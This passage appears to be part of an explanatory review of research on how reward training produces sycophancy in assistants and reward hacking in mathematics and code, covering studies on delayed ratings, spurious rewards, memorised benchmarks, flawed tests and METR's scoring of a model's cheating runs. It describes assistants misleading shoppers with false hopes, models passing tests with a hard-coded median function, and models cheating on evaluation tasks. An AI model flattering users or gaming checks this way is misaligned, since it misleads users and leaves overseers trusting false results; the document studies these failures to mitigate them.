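The trained models came from an earlier study by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which also tested a remedy. The simulated shopper rated the assistant only after making a decision and learning whether the product met the requirement. An assistant can raise an immediate rating by giving the shopper false hopes, but by the later rating the shopper has learned that they were false.

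In a test with 200 people, half the conversations used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

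People liked the two assistants about equally well when the conversation ended. A live trial that collected only immediate ratings, as OpenAI's largely did, would have shown almost no difference between them.

The remedy works only if developers can show the evaluator an outcome. In the shop, checking the specification again is enough. If someone asks whether to quit their job, the outcome may take years, so developers would need a model to simulate it. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the assistant's words can't influence it. But a simulation that predicts careers badly would still reward bad career advice. The benefit outside the shop was also small. On a separate test of sycophancy, the original model scored 68.5%, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on later ones.

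Developers can also use a prompt to change what a reward model penalises. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that their reward model scored. When they used the model to pick the best of several responses, its picks were less sycophantic with the request than without it.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested the instructions given to a judge during reinforcement learning. The judge, a language model, scored a small Llama model's responses against written criteria for one value, such as supportiveness, or for its opposite. The researchers measured inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsing a claim that calls for correction or failing to challenge it. Under the supportiveness criteria, the judge was to reward responses that "validate their views", though nobody had asked for sycophancy when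 generating the criteria.

| Judge's criteria | Inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Emphasise the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Emphasise its opposite | 36.9% |

The differences are small, but the gap between the first and last rows kept growing, from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to encourage agreement. With 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions.

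A judge that penalises all agreement would create a model that contradicts people who are right. To avoid this, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) balances the users' opinions in its DPO data so that the model can't succeed by always disagreeing.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition under which RLHF makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses to a prompt that agree with the user's mistake. In the notation used here, the RLHF optimum changes that share by

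p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is the average over the others, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀, and it changes little when p is close to 0 or 1, so a model that almost never agrees with a particular mistake is fairly safe.

When β is large, training is gentle, and the condition reduces to whether agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing responses then average 0.3, compared with 1 for corrections. If half the starting model's responses agree, training with the same reward model lowers that share to 45% when β = 2 but raises it to 85% when β = 0.5.

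Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising above its level in the starting model. It doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already has, and it requires a way to recognise which of the user's beliefs are false.

Whether real preference data favour agreement depends on who made the choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three data sets. For each, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less:

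| Data set | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement was legitimate, because the user was right. But real users on Chatbot Arena, whose votes most resemble thumbs ratings, strongly favoured agreement with wrong moral and interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data sets, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce.

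### Sycophancy without anyone's preference

Human preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy in the first place. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each training stage of three small open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Averaging their results over the three models gives:

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
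| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Most of the sycophancy was in place by the end of SFT. Preference tuning raised it in only four of the nine pairings of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The scores for base models are less certain because these models often gave incoherent answers that the researchers had to leave out.

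*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect for one of these models, OLMo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only about three points when users objected to the model's correct answers. The size of the effect evidently depends on how researchers elicit sycophancy.

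The cause was also unexpected, because OLMo 3 had apparently picked up sycophancy from a stronger model's responses that did not display it. For most of OLMo 3's preference data, nobody had compared the responses. The developers generated one with a strong model and one with a weak model, and labelled the strong model's response as preferred. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) could not find a sycophantic signal in these pairs, and removing 30,000 suspicious ones helped only slightly. The better predictor was how sycophantic the strong model was compared with the weak one.

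These results suggest that GPT-4o would still have been sycophantic to some degree without the thumbs ratings. They don't rule out that the ratings contributed, since the open models' developers did not train on such ratings.

### Rates in later models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. This range suggests that developers can largely prevent the behaviour, at least on single messages like these. The companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

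OpenAI had suspected that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. In this study, the researchers placed a one-paragraph description of the user before their message, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A description of someone else made little difference. The users were invented and the descriptions were unusually direct, so the effect of a real assistant's memory could be smaller.

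The user's attitude mattered more than the description. Without a description, the models agreed inappropriately with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement and 34% from users who did not.

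## Mathematics and code: rewards from answer keys and tests

Answer keys and software tests should tie reward to correctness more tightly than human evaluators do, because flattery can sway people but not automatic checks. However, some models improved at mathematics even when researchers gave rewards at random, and others have passed tests without doing the task.

### What the checking program sees

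MATH-500 is a widely used set of 500 competition problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of them: for how many whole numbers n greater than 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power? 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24. The number 24 has seven divisors greater than 1, so the answer is 7.

In training, the model writes several solutions and puts each final answer in a marked box, and a program compares the content of the box with the key. Four attempts might go like this:

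| Attempt | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the divisors of 24 and leaves out 1 | 7, in the box | 1 |
| Lists the divisors and leaves out 24 instead of 1 | 7, in the box | 1 |
| Counts all eight divisors | 8, in the box | 0 |
| Reasons correctly but leaves the box empty | 7, in the text | 0 |

GRPO then makes the first two attempts more likely, although the second made a mistake and reached 7 by luck. Wu and colleagues found a real case of this in one of their tests, where a Llama model got exactly one problem right on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and its reasoning on that problem was faulty.

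A model is more likely to be right by luck on multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding lucky guesses encourages a model to keep its flawed reasoning. It proposes writing wrong options that match typical mistakes, so that a model that makes one of those mistakes picks a wrong option.

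For code, the program runs tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The tests check that the function returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2; 2.5 for 4, 1, 3, 2; and 5 for a list that contains only 5.

| What the function does | Tests | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts a copy of the list and finds the middle | Passes | Done |
| Sorts the user's own list and finds the middle | Passes | Right median, but the user's data is now in a different order |
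| Takes the lower of the two middle numbers when the list has an even length | Fails | Done, by one accepted definition of the median |
| Returns 2, 2.5 and 5 for the three tested lists and 0 for any other | Passes | Not done |

The tests check only what the function returns for three lists. They can't detect when it breaks an unwritten requirement, such as leaving the user's data alone. They also reject code based on a reasonable reading of the instructions, which didn't specify which median to use.

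### Worked solutions with wrong answers

Developers also use answer keys before reinforcement learning, to choose demonstrations. They have a strong model write long worked solutions, in which it backtracks when an approach runs into a problem. They then discard the solutions that end in a wrong answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how much this filtering matters. They fine-tuned the Alibaba model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 solutions by another Alibaba model, and then damaged the solutions in various ways.

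| Solutions used for training | Average on four mathematics tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 16.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Wrong final answers throughout | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | 0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% | 13.3% |

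(The paper prints an average of 56.7% for the untrained model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

Solutions with wrong answers gave the model about three-quarters of the benefit of correct ones. The gap looks wider on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is three problems. Shuffling the steps of correct solutions removed most of the benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that a solution's structure matters and its content hardly does.

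The experiment shows that the model can learn correct methods from demonstrations that fail the check, but not that it could learn them from demonstrations with nothing correct in them. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that imitates these solutions still learns that the right digit is by far the most probable. This information disappears only when every digit is random, and the average score then falls to 2.7%. Solutions with wrong final answers may similarly consist mostly of sound steps.

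### Rewards by coin toss

Imitation copies every token, so a wrong last line may do little harm. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a wrong reward in reinforcement learning need not be much more damaging, even though the reward is the only thing that separates good attempts from bad ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, with GRPO in the usual way and changed only what earned a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

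| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The answer the model itself gave most often before training | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Anything at all in the answer box | +13.8 points |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound. That can't explain the improvement from the coin-toss reward, which carries no information about the answer. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by only 7.7 points more than the coin toss did.

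Models from other families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, improved little with wrong or random rewards, and some got worse. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Even within the Qwen family, the random reward did not clearly help the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, though every other reward did.

The age of the problems also mattered. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with random ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

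A model rewarded by coin toss may give many more correct answers after training, even though correctness played no part in its rewards. An increase in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that checking the answers caused it, which matters for the argument that training makes correctness the standard of success.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues point out that random rewards should not work merely because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average, so if most of the rewarded attempts are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and the upward and downward pushes should cancel out.

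The researchers' explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote a Python program and then made up the output, since it couldn't run code. It was right in 61% of those answers and 28% of the others. During training with wrong or random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% or higher. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from prose to code.

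The researchers tested this by making the model switch without any training. When it began each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, which fits the finding that Llama models did not have this habit. But when Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding wrong answers still raised accuracy on MATH-500, so the habit is only part of the explanation.

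Shao and colleagues attribute the tendency of random rewards to strengthen existing habits to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never holds it back. A token at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, so random rewards can favour what the model already tends to write.

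Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Accuracy often improved when they turned clipping off and sometimes fell when it was on. Shao and colleagues had seen no comparable improvement in 650 steps without clipping, although accuracy rose or fell by chance in other runs of theirs without it. Results vary so much between runs that a handful can easily support either side.

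### Remembered problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the MATH-500 problems. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, without the full question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

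They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The value is about 8586.0004. An exact match would almost never succeed on such numbers, so they used a graded reward:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the true value. An answer of 8586 earns a reward of nearly 1, and one off by 10 earns about 0.5. On these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the reward was accurate. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding inaccuracy quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards on MATH-500 mainly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

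Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this retrieval inside the model. After training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. The researchers traced the effect to a few of Qwen's middle layers, where they could raise or lower its score by strengthening or weakening certain units. However, they classed a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen if it had learned to solve it. They also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, on the same questions whatever the reward, and suggest that it came from better formatting and from abilities the model already had.

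Some of the reported gain may only reflect a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the chat format used in testing badly lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the improvement only restored what the model could do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found discrepancies between the papers' starting scores and official or standardised results.

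### Abilities already present

If memory were the whole explanation, random rewards would never help on new problems. Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help strong models but not weak ones. They report gains in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from DeepSeek's R1, including one run without clipping in which accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training broke down. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and R1 had been exposed to MATH-500, so this case does not rule out memory. Better evidence that exposure alone is not enough comes from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gained less even though it may also have seen the test.

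Their explanation uses a formula for how much of the push towards correct answers is lost, on average, when coin tosses replace the answer key:

average loss = c × (G − c) / G

Here G is the number of attempts at a question and c is the number that are correct. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or 2 are, so Chen and colleagues need a further argument about which kind of wrong reward causes the damage. The formula also describes only what a model loses. Under random rewards, the average push towards correct answers is zero for both strong and weak models, so the gain must come from something else.

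Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, looked for that source in the model's earlier training. They took copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training and tested them on computer-generated mathematics problems. In the early copies, even correct rewards achieved little. In later ones, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Random rewards produced large gains only in copies from mid-training, the stage when the developers switched from mostly web text to selected, more task-focused material.

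In one experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from just before this switch and one from just after it, and trained both 16 times on the same responses with the same random choices. When the later copy had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier copy gained 2.9. The state of the model being trained therefore matters, as well as the quality of the responses.

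With responses written by the earlier copy, the later copy gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs. Nearly all of that gain came from the best run, which went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. A developer would need an answer key to find out which run had gone well.

Mao and colleagues found that training could improve a model's mathematics even without any questions. They replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction was apparently enough for training to reinforce a way of working that the model already had.

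*Probe with Participation Trophies* rules out memorised problems as the full explanation, but the model may well have become familiar with similar problems through the mid-training material. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It also warns that any reward can look useful on a test older than the model.

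Correctness does drive some of the learning. Accurate rewards were the only ones that reliably helped on Wu's new arithmetic problems, and they did clearly better on AIME 2025. Under correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more code at first and then less as its reasoning in prose improved, whereas under the spurious rewards it kept writing code. But the gains from accurate rewards also depend on what the model has already learned. Two copies of OLMo 2 that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

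### Passing without doing the task

Even where the check does drive the learning, the model learns to pass the check, which it can do without accomplishing the intended task. Earning a high reward this way is called reward hacking. For example, the function that stores the answers 2, 2.5 and 5 for the three tested lists computes no medians, but it earns the same reward as a function that does.

Because the two programs earn the same reward, training does not favor either. The table shows the RLHF optimum for two tasks with invented starting shares, where passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. A smaller β means stronger training.

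| | Honest pass | Hack | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, before training | 30% | 1% | 69% |
| Easy task, β = 0.5 | 74% | 2% | 23% |
| Easy task, β = 0.2 | 95% | 3% | 1% |
| Hard task, before training | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Hard task, β = 0.5 | 0.7% | 7% | 92% |
| Hard task, β = 0.2 | 6% | 57% | 38% |

The easy task has 30 honest passes for every hack, both before and after training, while the hard task has ten hacks for every honest pass. Strong training raises the pass rate on the hard task from about 1% to 62%, and a developer who saw only the pass rate would think the model had learned to do the task.

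*Checking the Checkers* describes the same dependence in real experiments. A model that never produces the trick can't earn a reward with it, and whether hacking returns after it has declined depends partly on how much reward the model can earn honestly. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

Hacking can also go unnoticed for a long time. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This is also overoptimisation, but of a formula that a developer wrote instead of a reward model.

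Researchers can measure how often a model hacks by giving it tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions define the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 as 2.5 but the test accepts only 3, a function that follows the instructions must fail. Every pass therefore counts as a hack, and researchers don't have to judge the model's intentions.

### When cheating decides the score

On ordinary tasks, somebody has to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating:

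| Runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model.

Discarding runs in which a model cheats overstates its ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do honestly. Suppose it solves four of ten tasks, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluators discard the four cheating runs, the rate is four out of six, or 67%, because they have removed tasks that the model would probably have failed.

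METR was measuring a finished model, so its choice affected only a published number. In training, the same choice arises every time the reward program scores an attempt. If the program can't detect cheating, it counts cheating as success.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A check can also reject correct answers. Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 16% of the whole set even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

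Similarly, the function that takes the lower of two middle numbers is allowed by its instructions, but it fails because the test requires something the instructions don't mention. A model trained on the original solution can meet that requirement, so it can pass where a more capable programmer who hasn't seen the solution would fail.

A flawed test does more damage when it is used to reward a model than when it is used to rank one. Suppose three of four attempts solve the problem correctly but fail the test, while the fourth passes by a trick. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so training makes the trick more likely and the three correct solutions less likely.

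### Better checks

More thorough tests can help a great deal. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, correctness rose when programs had to pass every test, not just the two easiest, to earn the reward. New test cases also expose stored answers. The false median function fails as soon as a test includes a list it has not stored, just as newly generated arithmetic problems removed the advantage of remembered ones in Wu's experiment.

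Adding tests doesn't help when the existing tests reject a correct program. Developers instead have to make the instructions and the tests agree, for example by stating which median they want. Clear instructions also make cheating easier to identify, because it is clear whether a program follows them. Cheating can still be rewarded, though, because the reward depends on the tests.

Developers can also change how the parts of a reward combine. A model acting as a search agent may earn points for using its tools properly as well as for its final answer. If the program adds these points together, a wrong answer can still score well. Verma, whose search agent learned to exploit a combined reward, recommends awarding the other points only when the answer is correct. This prevents wrong answers from earning those points, but the reward is still only as reliable as the check on the answer.

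People can review what the checks miss. Reviewers found the flaws during OpenAI's audit, and anyone who reads the false median function will see that it computes nothing. Longer programs are harder to review, and even the experienced reviewers in the CriticGPT study overlooked many bugs. Reviewers also can't read every attempt in a training run, so developers have them inspect samples or repair the tests. How well the reward matches the task then depends again on what people notice, but they now have the test results, and correcting a faulty test once fixes it for every later attempt.
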